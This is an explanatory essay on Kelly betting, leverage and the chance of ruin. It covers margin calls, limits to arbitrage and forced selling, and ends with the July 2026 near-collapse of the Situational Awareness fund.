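The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that growing wealth as fast as possible is only one goal among many. He accepted Kelly's mathematics, conceding in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) that a Kelly bettor "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where N is the number of bets.

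Samuelson objected that a bet size very likely to leave an investor richer is not necessarily the best choice. The Kelly rule suits someone for whom doubling their wealth is exactly as good as halving it is bad, which is true if the value they place on money rises with its logarithm. Halving would hurt most people more than doubling would help them, so they should stake less than the Kelly amount. At 89, Samuelson still insisted in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only investors with logarithmic values should aim for the highest growth.

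Kelly partly answered this in 1956. He wrote that his rule had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. It uses logarithms because the logarithms of gains and losses add up over repeated bets, so luck averages out. But he accepted that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler felt about being broke or rich. That exception applies to an investor with one forecast and a few years to wait.

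William Ziemba, a finance professor who had worked with Thorp, agreed in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) that the objections were theoretically correct, and illustrated them with a simulation. A gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. Across 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting produced a median final wealth of $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 13% of the runs ended with a loss, and the worst ended with $18. With half Kelly, the median was $8,043 and only one run ended with more than $100,000, but under 5% ended with a loss and the worst ended with $145.

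Ziemba thought these results were a reason to use the rule with care, but not to abandon it. Ziemba also cited the economist Harry Markowitz, who defended the claim that a Kelly investor does better "in the long run" on the grounds that, after some point, that investor will almost certainly stay ahead forever. Markowitz added that this need not matter to an investor with a finite life and bills to pay.

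The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. If an investor's risk aversion is γ and the logarithms of returns follow a bell curve, the best stake is 1/γ of the Kelly fraction. An investor who values wealth logarithmically has a γ of 1 and should stake the full Kelly fraction. An investor with a γ of 2 should use half Kelly, which many supporters of the rule recommend anyway. With a γ of 4, the value Pástor and Veronesi used in their model, the best leverage for Brown's portfolio is 0.4x, which leaves 60% of the money in cash. Samuelson's objection therefore gives most investors a reason to stake less than Kelly, and supports larger stakes only for people whose γ is below 1.

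### Donors who would take more risk

Donors are most often said to have such low risk aversion. Someone saving for retirement gains less from a second million dollars than from the first. For a small donor to a large cause, the second million may be worth almost as much as the first, because it could buy nearly as many malaria nets. Such a donor would care about average wealth, which rises with every increase in leverage. In Brown's example, the donor would prefer 4x leverage to 1.6x, and 10x to 4x.

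*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a post on an online forum, extends this argument to recommend that most donors stake everything they plan to give on a 51% chance of doubling it, as long as losing would not seriously harm others. After ten such bets in a row, a donor's expected wealth would be up 22%, but the chance of having any money left would be one in 840. The post makes an exception for the very largest donors, because each extra dollar does less good as they give more. It presents this as a factual disagreement with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who expected the value of extra money to fall more slowly.

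In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that the small donor's reasoning is flawed because other donors to the same cause own similar investments. When the small donor loses 10%, the others probably do too, so the cause has less money and each dollar matters more. The donor should therefore consider how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the cause's total funding grows.

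Christiano still concluded that donors should take more risk than other investors. Shares had historically returned so much more than safe assets that even someone who values money logarithmically should hold a lot of them, and Christiano suspected that other donors were investing too cautiously. This is mainly an argument for owning shares instead of bonds and gives little support to 4x leverage on a single theme.

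The economist Philip Trammell argued for more caution in *Against much financial risk tolerance*. A critic replied in the comments that a donor can always find another poor household to help, so extra money should lose value more slowly for donors than for individuals. The critic also doubted that the need for donations closely follows the stock market. Trammell answered that the considerations on both sides were hard to quantify, and that writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with donations, had given too little weight to those favouring caution. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, added that caution makes sense when a young charity has only a few funders, because it needs a steady income to get started.

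A correct AI forecast could be an exception to Christiano's point about shared losses, because he allowed that donors might take more risk when they trust an insight that the market does not share. Trammell's post lists a similar argument, and its main example is the belief that effective altruists understand better than most investors that a huge AI boom may be coming. The critic, who favoured more risk in general, did not find this argument especially strong. If many of the movement's donors act on the same insight, they will own the same AI shares and lose money together, which is the problem Christiano originally raised.

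High leverage also undermines the assumption that the donor is small. In Brown's example at 4x leverage, average wealth after three years is 122 times the starting amount. Half of that average comes from outcomes in which wealth grows more than 49,000-fold, which together have a probability of about one in 3,800. In those outcomes, a donor who started with $1 million would have over $49 billion, far too much for the last million to do as much good as the first.

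## The chance of ruin before the forecast comes true

An investor's average wealth after three years means little if a lender sells the shares in the first year. Ruin is a loss so large that the investor cannot continue the trade. A borrower is ruined if, on any day before the forecast comes true, the price falls to the level at which the lender sells, even if it recovers later. In an essay on the Situational Awareness fund, Moontower wrote that anyone who uses leverage claims to be right about "timing AND path". A short formula gives the chance that the price will touch that level before the forecast comes true, even if the forecast is certain to be right.

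### How far the price has to fall

The fund with 4x leverage, which borrowed $300 million to buy four million shares at $100, has no equity left once the price falls to $75. If its lender requires 15% equity, the margin call comes much sooner. According to Wall Street Prep's *Maintenance Margin*, a margin call is triggered when the position's value falls to the loan divided by one minus the requirement. For this fund, that is $353 million, or about $88 a share, a fall of 12%.

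A 15% requirement is realistic for a large account, although it is below the minimum for ordinary ones. US brokers offer portfolio margin accounts, where they set the requirement by testing how much the holdings would lose in a bad market. According to Moontower, these accounts need at least $110,000 to open and allow leverage of about 6.7x on diversified shares, equivalent to a 15% requirement. Brokers allow less leverage on concentrated portfolios.

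### A share that is certain to triple

Suppose an investor knows that a $100 share will trade at $300 in exactly three years, but not how the price will get there. We could generate millions of random price paths, in which each day's percentage change is independent of the others, and discard every path that doesn't end at $300. The chance of ruin is the proportion of the remaining paths that reached the price that would ruin the investor.

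The calculation uses logarithms, because percentage changes multiply while their logarithms add. Let *x* be the rise to the final price on this scale, which is 1.10 for a tripling. Let *a* be the size of the fatal fall, which is 0.29 for a fall of 25%. If *T* is the number of years and σ is the yearly volatility, the chance of suffering the fall first is

exp(−2*a*(*a* + *x*) / (σ²*T*)).

Liao and Theodosopoulos proved an equivalent formula in *Study on optimal timing of mark-to-market for contingent credit risk control*. They were studying the lender's side of the problem, which is how far a contract's value might rise above the collateral behind it if the lender can revalue the contract only once or twice.

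The proof uses what *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes* (2018) calls the reflection principle. (Brownian motion is a random walk with infinitely small steps.) Each path that falls to $75 and later ends at $300 has a mirror image. The two paths are identical until they first touch $75, and after that each rise in the original becomes a fall of the same size on the logarithmic scale, and vice versa. The original path quadruples from $75 to $300, so its mirror image ends at a quarter of $75, or $18.75. If the random walk has no trend, the two paths are equally likely.

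Every path that ends at $18.75 must have passed $75 on its way down, so each is the mirror image of a path that touched $75 and ended at $300. The chance that a path ending at $300 touched $75 along the way is therefore the likelihood of ending near $18.75 divided by the likelihood of ending near $300. With 60% volatility, that chance is 48%.

The formula does not include the share's expected return. A stronger upward trend would make every path that ends at $300 more likely by the same factor, so it would not change the fraction of those paths that dipped to $75 first.

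The next table applies the formula to a share with 60% volatility. The investor borrows once, pays no interest and never adjusts the position. The third and fourth columns assume that the lender waits until the equity is gone before selling. The last two columns assume that the lender requires 15% equity and sells everything at the first margin call, after which the investor stays in cash.

| Leverage | Value of $1 if the trade survives | Chance of a wipe-out | Average value of $1 | Chance of a margin call | Average value of $1 if the lender sells at the call |
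|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | $3 | 0% | $3.00 | 0% | $3.00 |
| 1.5x | $4 | 1% | $3.95 | 3% | $3.89 |
| 2x | $5 | 10% | $4.50 | 20% | $4.03 |
| 3x | $7 | 32% | $4.74 | 55% | $3.37 |
| 4x | $9 | 48% | $4.70 | 75% | $2.62 |

With a patient lender, going from 2x to 4x leverage adds 20 cents to average wealth and makes a total loss almost five times as likely. Average wealth peaks at around 3x, so even a donor who cares only about the average would have no reason to borrow more than that. In Brown's example, the average kept rising with leverage because a few investors made enormous gains, but here the final price is fixed and nobody can make more than $9.

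With an impatient lender, the 4x investor knows the final price but still does worse on average than someone who never borrowed. Brokers are allowed to sell everything, and FINRA warns that a firm may sell enough to pay off the whole loan even if a smaller sale would meet the call. After such a sale, the 4x investor would have 53 cents left of each dollar. Reinvesting that in the shares without borrowing would turn it into $1.80 by the end of the third year and raise the overall average to about $3.58.

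At 4x leverage, about 90% of wipe-outs happen in the first year, before the price has risen well above $75. An investor who gets through that year has only about an 8% chance of losing everything in the next two. Having survived with a large loan is therefore reassuring only if the price has risen and the investor hasn't borrowed more against the gains.

### Delays, calmer shares and bigger gains

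The odds of ruin depend heavily on the assumptions about the share. The table below shows the odds when one assumption changes at a time and, as before, the lender waits until the equity is gone.

| What happens to the price | Chance of a wipe-out at 2x | Chance of a wipe-out at 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in three years with 60% volatility | 10% | 48% |
| Triples in three years with 40% volatility | 0.6% | 19% |
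| Triples in three years with 80% volatility | 27% | 66% |
| Triples in four years with 60% volatility | 18% | 57% |
| Triples in six years with 60% volatility | 32% | 69% |
| Rises tenfold in three years with 60% volatility | 2% | 25% |
| Ends three years where it began, with 60% volatility | 41% | 86% |

The four-year row describes an investor who was right about the size of the rise but expected it to take three years. The *AI 2027* scenario ran ahead of actual AI progress by about the same proportion. For a 2x investor, the extra year nearly doubles the risk of ruin. Time and volatility enter the formula only through σ²*T*, the total variance over the wait, so doubling the wait increases the risk as much as raising volatility from 60% to 85%.

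Even an investor with 4x leverage who knows that a share will rise tenfold still has a one in four chance of losing everything first. The bottom row shows what happens if the forecast gain never comes. An investor without debt would get their money back, but one with 4x leverage would probably have lost everything along the way.

Diversification helps because a portfolio of AI shares is usually less volatile than a typical share in it, although the reduction is small if the same news moves all the shares. At the 50% volatility that Brown assumed for a concentrated AI portfolio, an investor whose holdings are certain to triple eventually still has a 35% chance of being wiped out first with 4x leverage, and a 4% chance with 2x.

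### How often Kelly bettors lose half their money

The investor in those tables borrows once and holds. A Kelly investor trades constantly to keep leverage fixed, which means selling after every fall. In theory, that prevents a total loss, because the stake shrinks along with the investor's wealth, but the losses can still be very large.

Thorp gives a simple rule for them. If someone stakes *c* times the Kelly fraction, the chance that their wealth ever falls to a share *s* of its starting value is

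*s*^(2/*c* − 1).

At full Kelly, *c* is 1, so the chance equals *s*. The investor has a 50% chance of falling to half the starting amount at some point, and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of it.

| Stake | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 80% | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 99% |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | 0.8% | 89% |
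| Full Kelly | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| One and a half times Kelly | 79% | 58% | 56% |
| Twice Kelly | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The exponent in Thorp's rule is twice the growth rate of wealth divided by its variance. Raising the stake from half to full Kelly increases the growth rate by a third but quadruples the variance, so the exponent drops from 3 to 1. At twice Kelly, the growth rate and the exponent are both zero, so wealth is certain to fall to any given level if the investor continues for long enough. The edge and the volatility cancel out of the formula. The odds are therefore the same for an excellent opportunity and a mediocre one, provided the investor measures wealth against cash and has estimated the Kelly fraction correctly.

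These are the odds over an unlimited time, and an investor with a three-year forecast has less time to lose money. In Brown's example, with a 40% edge and 50% volatility, the chance of losing half within three years is about 9% at half Kelly and 40% at full Kelly. At 4x leverage, which is two and a half times Kelly for that portfolio, the chance is 89%.

Investors usually measure a drawdown from the latest peak, and large falls from a peak are more common than large falls below the starting amount. Thorp's odds apply again from each new peak. A client who joins a full Kelly fund at its peak has a 50% chance of someday losing half their investment, even if the fund's first clients remain far ahead. A full Kelly investor who never stops is certain to eventually lose half of some earlier peak. In Thorp's experience, most cautious people who use the Kelly rule find large losses uncomfortably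 frequent and reduce their stakes.

The rule is exact only under ideal conditions. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) notes that no general formula gives the chance of a deep fall below starting wealth for an arbitrary set of bets, although simulation can always estimate it. *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments* supports the rule's general pattern with simulations of a hypothetical asset. Large drawdowns grew more likely as the stake increased, and stakes below the Kelly fraction reduced them considerably.

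### Gambler's ruin

Blaise Pascal posed the original version of this problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a form of it the next year. Two players repeatedly bet a fixed amount until one of them has all the money. If the game is fair, each player's chance of going broke equals the other player's share of the total. A player with $10 will go broke 99% of the time against an opponent with $990, and is certain to go broke against an opponent with unlimited money.

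A gambler is less likely to go broke in a favourable game. If the gambler wins each bet with probability *p*, loses with probability *q*, and starts with enough money to cover *n* losses in a row, the chance of ever going broke against an opponent with unlimited money is (*q*/*p*)^*n*. With the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a player who starts with $25 and always bets $1 on heads has a 0.004% chance of ever going broke. Always betting $5 raises that chance to 13%, and always betting $25 raises it to 67%.

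The $5 player and a Kelly player both start by betting 20% of their $25. But after four straight losses, the $5 player has $5 left and bets all of it, while the Kelly player has about $10 and bets about $2. Thorp's drawdown rule is the gambler's ruin formula applied to the logarithm of wealth, with infinitely small steps.

An investor who buys shares with a loan and holds them is more like Huygens's gambler than Kelly's. The investor still has the same number of shares after a loss, so each further one-dollar fall in the share price takes the same amount from a smaller amount of equity.

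The classical formula also shows how much a correct forecast helps that investor. *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes* gives the probability that a random walk without a trend rises by *a* before it falls by *b* as *b*/(*a* + *b*). The same rule applies to a fairly priced share if its price moves continuously and cash earns nothing. The chance of a $100 share reaching $300 before it falls to $75 is then 25/225, or one in nine. An investor with 4x leverage who sells at $300 gets nine times their money, so on average they break even. If the price is certain to be $300 in three years, the investor's chance of surviving to collect rises from 11% to 52%, which still leaves a 48% chance of ruin.

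### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that prices move smoothly through every level, so a lender can always sell exactly at the trigger. Real prices can jump past that level. Thorp cites October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell 23% in a single day. An investor who started that day with 2x leverage would have ended it at 2.85x. A fund that started at 4x with $100 million of equity would have had $8 million left, and a slightly larger fall would have left it owing more than its assets were worth.

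Jumps make very deep falls more likely, so they raise the chance of ruin most at low leverage, where the formula makes ruin look unlikely. Shares in the memory-chip maker Sandisk had fallen 53% from their peak by late July 2026, according to 许's *Margin Call响起！AI暴跌导致对冲基金“史诗级”亏损，高盛、摩根大通率先追保*. Anyone who had bought at the peak with 2x leverage would have lost everything. When the trigger is close to the current price, jumps could either raise or lower the chance of ruin, because if a few extreme days account for much of a share's volatility, its ordinary days must be calmer than the formula assumes.

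Volatility also changes over time. The formula gives the same result whether the swings come early or late, as long as the total variance is the same. But shares tend to swing more after they have fallen, which adds variance to paths already close to the trigger. An investor who estimates volatility from a calm, rising market will therefore underestimate the risk. Lenders also often demand more collateral when volatility rises, which can move the trigger closer. According to 许, market swings automatically set off many of the margin calls that hedge funds received that July.

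Interest makes the odds worse. If the fund with $300 million of debt borrows at 6% a year and adds the interest to the loan, it owes $357 million after three years, and the price at which its equity disappears rises from $75 to about $89. This increases the chance of a wipe-out before a guaranteed tripling from 48% to 52% at 4x leverage, and from 10% to 13% at 2x. If the fund survives at 4x, each dollar invested ends up worth $8.43 instead of $9.

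Some omissions make the tables too pessimistic. An investor with spare cash can meet a margin call, and one who sells some shares before the trigger can keep the rest. Also, not all lenders monitor the price continuously. FINRA says that some firms may still calculate margin only at the end of the day, and its new intraday rule does not cover portfolio margin accounts. Checking only at the close lowers the chance of a wipe-out at 4x from 48% to about 45%, and the chance of a margin call from 75% to about 71%. The reductions are small because a price that dips below the trigger during the day often closes below it soon afterwards.

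The formula also assumes that the investor is too small to affect the price. A large fund pushes the price up while it is buying, which makes its early results look better. When it has to sell to meet a margin call, it pushes the price down and makes another call more likely, so its chance of ruin is higher than that of a small investor with the same forecast and leverage.

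## How lenders, clients and rivals force an early investor to sell

Other people, as well as the share price, determine whether investors survive until their forecast comes true. Clients can take their money out of a fund, lenders can change the terms of a loan, and rival traders can sell first when they see a fund is in trouble. All three are most likely to act after the price has moved against the fund, which is when a manager with a correct forecast expects the largest profit.

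Economists call these problems limits to arbitrage, the reasons informed investors cannot or will not trade enough to correct a wrong price. Textbook arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, at no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how even this can lose money. Suppose a futures contract on German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and an identical one costs 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down 6,500 marks as security. The two prices will eventually meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks, and a trader who doesn't have the money must close the trade at a loss.

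### Clients who judge by recent returns

Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients usually know too little about the strategy to judge it directly. When a fund loses money, they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. They can reasonably withdraw some of their money, even if the manager knows the opportunity has just improved.

Shleifer and Vishny's model of forced selling has three dates. An asset is worth 1, which the fund managers know and their clients don't. At the third date, everyone learns the value and the price becomes 1. Until then, misinformed investors, known as noise traders, hold the price down. At the first date, their pessimism alone would lower it to 0.7. The managers have 0.2 to invest and spend all of it on the asset, which raises the price to 0.9.

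By the second date, the noise traders have either recognised their mistake, so that the price is 1, or become more pessimistic, so that the price would be 0.6 without the managers. If they have become more pessimistic, the managers have lost money and their clients withdraw some of the rest. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, each 1% loss reduces the managers' funds by 1.2%, of which 0.2% is withdrawals. These withdrawals lower the price further, which leads to more withdrawals, until the price settles at 0.764 with 0.164 left in the funds.

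The managers own 3.6% less of the asset than before, although the return from holding it to the third date has risen from 11% to 31%. In the next table, only the clients' reaction changes. The managers are assumed to have invested everything at the first date because they thought the bad case sufficiently unlikely.

| What clients do after each 1% loss | Price at the second date | Managers' remaining funds | Change in the amount of the asset they own |
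|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost money | 0.80 | 0.20 | +12.5% |
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Withdraw another 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.16 | −3.6% |
| Withdraw another 1% | 0.72 | 0.12 | −25% |
| Withdraw another 2% | 0.60 | 0 | −100% |

In the bottom row, the managers lose a third of their money on the asset and their clients withdraw the rest. The price ends up where it would have been if only noise traders had been in the market. Anyone who buys then is certain to earn 67%, but the managers who understood the asset have nothing left to invest.

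Managers who foresee that clients may withdraw money invest less from the start. If the bad case has a 50% chance, the managers in the original example invest only 0.174 of their 0.2 at the first date, and the price is 0.874 instead of 0.9. In the model, prices are therefore further from true value even before any client withdraws money.

Shleifer and Vishny's result that nervous clients make prices less accurate applies to extreme situations, in which managers have already invested everything. If a price recovers gradually, early gains attract new money, which can speed up the recovery. They thought something like the extreme case had happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds bought the shares after a sharp fall, but prices kept falling. The funds lost most of the money they managed and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares then produced very high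 returns, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to earn them.

New funds are more vulnerable than established ones because their clients have fewer past results to weigh against a bad year. Managers may also sell before anyone forces them to, fearing that another loss would bring a rush of withdrawals.

### When a wrong price gets worse

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990) used the term "noise trader risk" for the danger that noise traders will push a wrong price even further from true value. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) summarises the 1990 model, in which informed traders dislike risk and have short horizons. They care about the price at which they will have to sell, even if they know exactly what the asset will be worth later.

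Suppose a share costs $90 and will certainly be worth $100 in two years. After one year, its price is equally likely to be $100 or $76. An investor who can wait two years is sure to gain 11%, but one who must sell after a year will get $88 on average, a loss of about 2%, and may prefer not to buy.

A short horizon can also make a sound strategy fail. Shares that are cheap relative to the value of a company's assets have historically done better than expensive ones. But according to Shleifer and Vishny, a portfolio of them beat the S&P 500 in only about 60% of one-year periods, though much more often over five years. A manager whose clients judge the strategy after one year therefore has about a 40% chance of looking wrong.

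### Selling after losses and buying after gains

Lenders often act faster than clients. Suppose a fund has $1 million of equity and $4 million of assets, and its lender allows at most 4x leverage. If the assets fall 5%, they are worth $3.8 million. The fund still owes $3 million, so its equity is $0.8 million and its leverage is 4.75x. With that equity it may hold only $3.2 million of assets, so it must sell $0.6 million, or 16% of what it owns.

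If a fund starts with equity of 1 and keeps its leverage at *L*, a fall of *r* in its assets forces it to sell

*L*(*L* − 1)*r*.

The multiplier *L*(*L* − 1) is 2 at 2x leverage, 6 at 3x and 12 at 4x. An investor who hasn't borrowed doesn't have to sell.

The same rule makes the fund buy after gains. If its assets rise 5%, to 4.2, its equity rises to 1.2 and its leverage falls to 3.5x. A manager who considers 4x the right leverage will then borrow another 0.6 and buy more shares at the higher price, although no lender requires it. If the price then returns to where it started, the fund will have lost about 3% of its original equity.

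A fund that borrows to buy more shares as the price rises also loses the protection its gains would have provided. Suppose a fund buys shares at 4x leverage and the price doubles. If it has borrowed nothing more, its leverage is now 1.6x, and the price would have to fall 62.5% to wipe out its equity. If it has kept borrowing to stay at 4x, a sudden fall of 25% would wipe it out.

A large fund's sales also push the price down. Suppose the price falls by 2% of its starting level whenever the 4x fund sells a tenth of its original holding. The first sale then lowers the price by about another 3%, which takes leverage back above 4x and forces another sale. When the sales end, the price has fallen about 11.5%, including the initial 5%. The fund has sold a third of its shares and lost about 40% of its equity, instead of the 20% it would have lost from the initial fall alone. If a fund with 2x leverage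 owned the same number of shares, the price would fall only about 6.3%.

### Lenders who ask for more after a fall

The calculation above assumes that the lender's limit stays the same. If the lender responds to the 5% fall by raising the required equity from 25% to 30%, the fund can hold only 2.67 of assets and must sell 1.13 instead of 0.6. One bank made this change during the crash of October 1987 for all its loans to specialists, the firms responsible for trading particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The deposit required to trade an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that month.

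*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, describes two feedback loops that make each other worse. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' equity, so they sell and prices fall further. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to the price swings by demanding more collateral for each share, which also forces traders to sell. Lenders demand more because they can't tell whether the price fell because of bad news about the company or because other traders were forced to sell.

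Their numerical example shows how suddenly this can happen. A share that used to trade at 130 is now worth 120. Some investors want to sell 30 shares before most of the usual buyers have arrived, and professional traders have 900 to buy them with. The lender requires the traders to put up more per share the further the price has moved: about 23 if the price is still 130, 30 if it is 120 and 44 if it is 100.

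At a price of 120, the traders can just afford all 30 shares, so the price holds. But if the price is much lower, each share requires more collateral and the traders can buy fewer, which keeps the price low. The price can therefore also settle at about 94. If the traders first lose 150 of their 900 on something else, the price can no longer hold at 120 and must be low.

A lender who knew that the share was worth 120 could ask for less security at a price of 94, because the price would probably rise. Such informed lenders make the market more stable. But few lenders will share an investor's unusual AI forecast, so the investor should expect stricter terms after a fall.

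### Rivals who sell first

Other traders can profit from knowing that a fund must sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) gives an example in which two funds each own eight shares. The price is 116, and every share sold lowers it by 1. If one fund has to sell all its shares and the other does nothing, the price falls to 108 and the seller receives 896.

But the rival fund knows the price is about to fall, so it sells its own eight shares at the same time. The price drops to 100, and the fund that was forced to sell receives only 864. The rival then buys ten shares, raising the price to 110. It sold eight shares for 864 and bought eight back for 832, making a profit of 32, the same amount its selling cost the other fund. The rival keeps selling even when the price is below 110, although it knows the price will return to that level.

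Competition among rivals reduces the damage, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In another version of the example, where a third of the traders are in trouble, the price falls below its later level by 3.3 with two rivals, by 0.8 with six and by 0.3 with 18. If the rivals have enough unused money, they start buying immediately and the price rises. A fund can then benefit from announcing its sale in advance. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the sale secret, but secrecy makes it hard to find new investors or lenders, who will want to know what the fund owns and why it needs money.

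Rivals can also force a fund to sell. If their selling pushes the price below the level at which the fund's lender demands money, the fund has to sell even if it could have survived the original loss. Its sales may then lower the price enough to force other funds to sell.

A fund's lenders can race one another to sell in the same way. The finance blogger Craig Pirrong (2026), in *A Story as Old as Time*, recalls the collapse of Archegos, a highly leveraged investment fund. Its prime brokers agreed to take over its shares and sell them gradually, but each could do better by selling before the rest. Morgan Stanley sold $5 billion of the shares, the others followed, and prices collapsed. Pirrong argues that having a single buyer for the whole portfolio avoids this race, as happened when the Situational Awareness fund had to sell in July 2026.

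### Why informed traders wait for one another

Even traders with plenty of money may wait before betting against a wrong price. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2002 model, no trader is large enough to correct the price alone, so it changes only once enough of them have acted. They discover the error at different times, and none knows how many others have noticed it. Holding a position while waiting is expensive, partly because short sellers pay to borrow shares, so each trader wants to act shortly before the others do.

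A trader in the model acts when the expected yearly gain from a correction matches the yearly cost of holding the position. If a share is 20% too expensive and a short position costs 10% of its price a year, the trader waits until the likelihood of a correction reaches a rate of 50% a year. If the share is 40% too expensive, the required rate is only 25% a year, so larger pricing errors end sooner. The correction depends on other traders, who are also waiting, so each trader's delay gives the rest a reason to delay. Errors last longer when positions cost more to hold or when all the traders take longer to notice the error.

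Eventually every trader knows that the price is wrong. But traders don't know who found out first, so even the last to find out can't yet be sure that the others know. Later they can be sure that the others know, but not yet that the others are all sure of this too. Some doubt of this kind remains however long the error lasts, so the traders can't settle on a date just by reasoning about what the others will do.

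*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) applies this idea to a price that is too high and still rising. Informed traders keep the asset because they earn more by holding it than by leaving early. If it grows 20 percentage points a year faster than cash, and a crash would cut its price by 40%, a trader will hold it until the risk of a crash reaches a rate of 50% a year. The bubble can continue even though the informed traders together have enough money to end it. Someone who shorted the asset as soon as they noticed it was overpriced could run out of money before the price fell.

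News can end the wait because everyone sees it at once, so it may move prices by much more than its content justifies. This could explain sharp falls such as the one on November 5, 2026, though the election results also threatened data center construction directly.

The waiting problem also affects which information traders use. A trader gains little from acting on information that other traders ignore, even if it matters more than the information they use. An investor with a correct timeline forecast may therefore have to wait both for evidence that the forecast is right and for other traders to start caring about timelines.

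### Evidence from real markets

The evidence that clients withdraw money after losses is fairly direct. Shleifer and Vishny cite research by Ippolito and by Warther which found that clients withdrew money from mutual funds that performed poorly. Warther also found that investors' deposits and withdrawals affected the returns of the securities the funds held. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a study by Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino of convertible bonds, which owners can exchange for shares. When the hedge funds that usually trade these bonds lost capital, the bonds' prices moved significantly away from their estimated value.

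For lenders, the best evidence comes from the specialist firms in New York. Coughenour and Saad compared shares handled by the same firm with other shares, and found that those with the same firm tended to become harder to trade on the same days. The effect was stronger when the firm had less capital, and it weakened after specialists merged. The change after mergers makes it less likely that firms with little capital simply handled shares that were similar in other ways. A government report on the 1987 crash found that 13 specialist units had no buying power left by the end of October 19.

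Measuring how far these spirals move prices is much harder. When Brunnermeier and Pedersen wrote about the crisis that began in 2007, losses on risky mortgages had reached several hundred billion dollars, about 5% of the stock market's value, while shares had lost over $8 trillion. The difference is at best an upper limit on the spirals' effect, because a recession was also reducing company profits.

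The evidence on rivals is weaker still, since selling ahead of a distressed fund looks much like selling because of bad news. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Cai's finding that traders in Chicago exploited their knowledge of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management's positions in Treasury bond futures. Pedersen's *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the 2005 model's predicted price path with the returns of a common computer-driven share strategy from August 3 to 14, 2007, when many funds using such strategies were selling. The comparison covers a single episode, so it illustrates the model but hardly tests it. A trader quoted by Moontower said this kind of predatory trading was common in commodities, but knew of no share-trading team that did it.

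Prices can stay wrong for a long time. Abreu and Brunnermeier cite a study by Dammon and colleagues of three RJR Nabisco bonds that differed only in how they paid interest. The bond that paid cash traded at a huge premium to the others for two years, which ordinary trading costs could not explain. This shows that the mispricing lasted, but not that traders were waiting for one another.

### Why patient money doesn't solve the problem

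Investors who can wait should be able to buy what others are forced to sell, and sometimes they do. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, the managers buy more of the asset if their clients replace the lost money, and the price falls only to 0.80. Enough outside buyers with their own money could also limit the fall, and the original managers would then not have to sell. Clients may also be more patient if they compare a manager with others who use the same strategy, because they can see that the others are losing money too.

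Most clients don't want to lock up their money, because they might be stuck with a bad manager for years. Closed-end funds, which never have to return their investors' money on demand, held only about a third of one percent of US shares ($20.1 billion of $6,006 billion), according to figures Shleifer and Vishny took from a 1993 fact book. The figure is old and leaves out other patient investors, including people who invest their own savings, but clients still have the same reason to be reluctant. A good manager can't easily reassure them by charging only for success, because a bad manager could make the same offer and hope to be lucky.

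Patient investors also need to understand what they are buying. Someone with plenty of money but no knowledge of AI hardware can't tell a forced sale from a sale by people who know the company is in trouble. Investors who do understand the shares have often already bought them with borrowed money and are suffering the same losses.

Keeping money ready for a crisis also means missing the gains from investing it, so traders in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's 2005 model do it only if they expect to find bargains later. If they held enough to absorb every forced sale, there would be no bargains. Suppose there are ten funds, and a 10% chance that one of them will have to sell everything. Each keeps only about 1% of its investing capacity in reserve. When one fund is forced to sell, the other nine can together buy only about a tenth of its shares.

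A lender can force a fund to sell even if the fund's clients have agreed to stay for three years. If the lender limits the fund's assets to four times its equity and the fund has borrowed up to that limit, a 5% fall in the assets' value forces it to sell 16% of them.

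## The near-collapse of the Situational Awareness fund in July 2026

Many clients of the Situational Awareness fund had agreed to leave their money in until at least September 2026 (张, *AI股神”致信投资者*), but its lenders had made no such promise. When AI shares fell in July, the lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares. It lost 67% that month. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had become famous for a timeline forecast, and much of what he had predicted about the technology had already come true.

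### From essay to fund

Aschenbrenner studied economics and mathematics, worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and joined OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information, which he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In it, he argued that the computing power used to train AI and the efficiency of its algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, and that nothing obvious would stop either trend soon.

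According to Stock Alarm (2026), the essay predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could replace a remote office worker, by the end of 2027, and superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. The essay also predicted AI data centers drawing one gigawatt of power by 2026 and ten gigawatts by 2028. It expected the US government to merge the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

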